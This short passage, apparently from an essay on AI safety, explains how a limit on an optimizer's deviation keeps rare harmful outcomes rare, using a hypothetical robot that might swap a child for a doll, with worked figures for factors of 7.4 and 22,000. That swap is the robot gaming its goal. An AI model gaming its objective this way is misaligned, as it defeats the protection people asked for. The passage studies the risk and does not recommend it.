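A limit is most useful when the harmful outcome is already rare in the system's ordinary behaviour. If the original robot would replace a child with a doll once for every million times it kept the child safe, a factor of 7.4 leaves this extremely unlikely, while a factor of 22,000 brings it to about once in 45. The penalty gives no such protection against mistakes the robot already makes often, such as guarding a reflection in a mirror.
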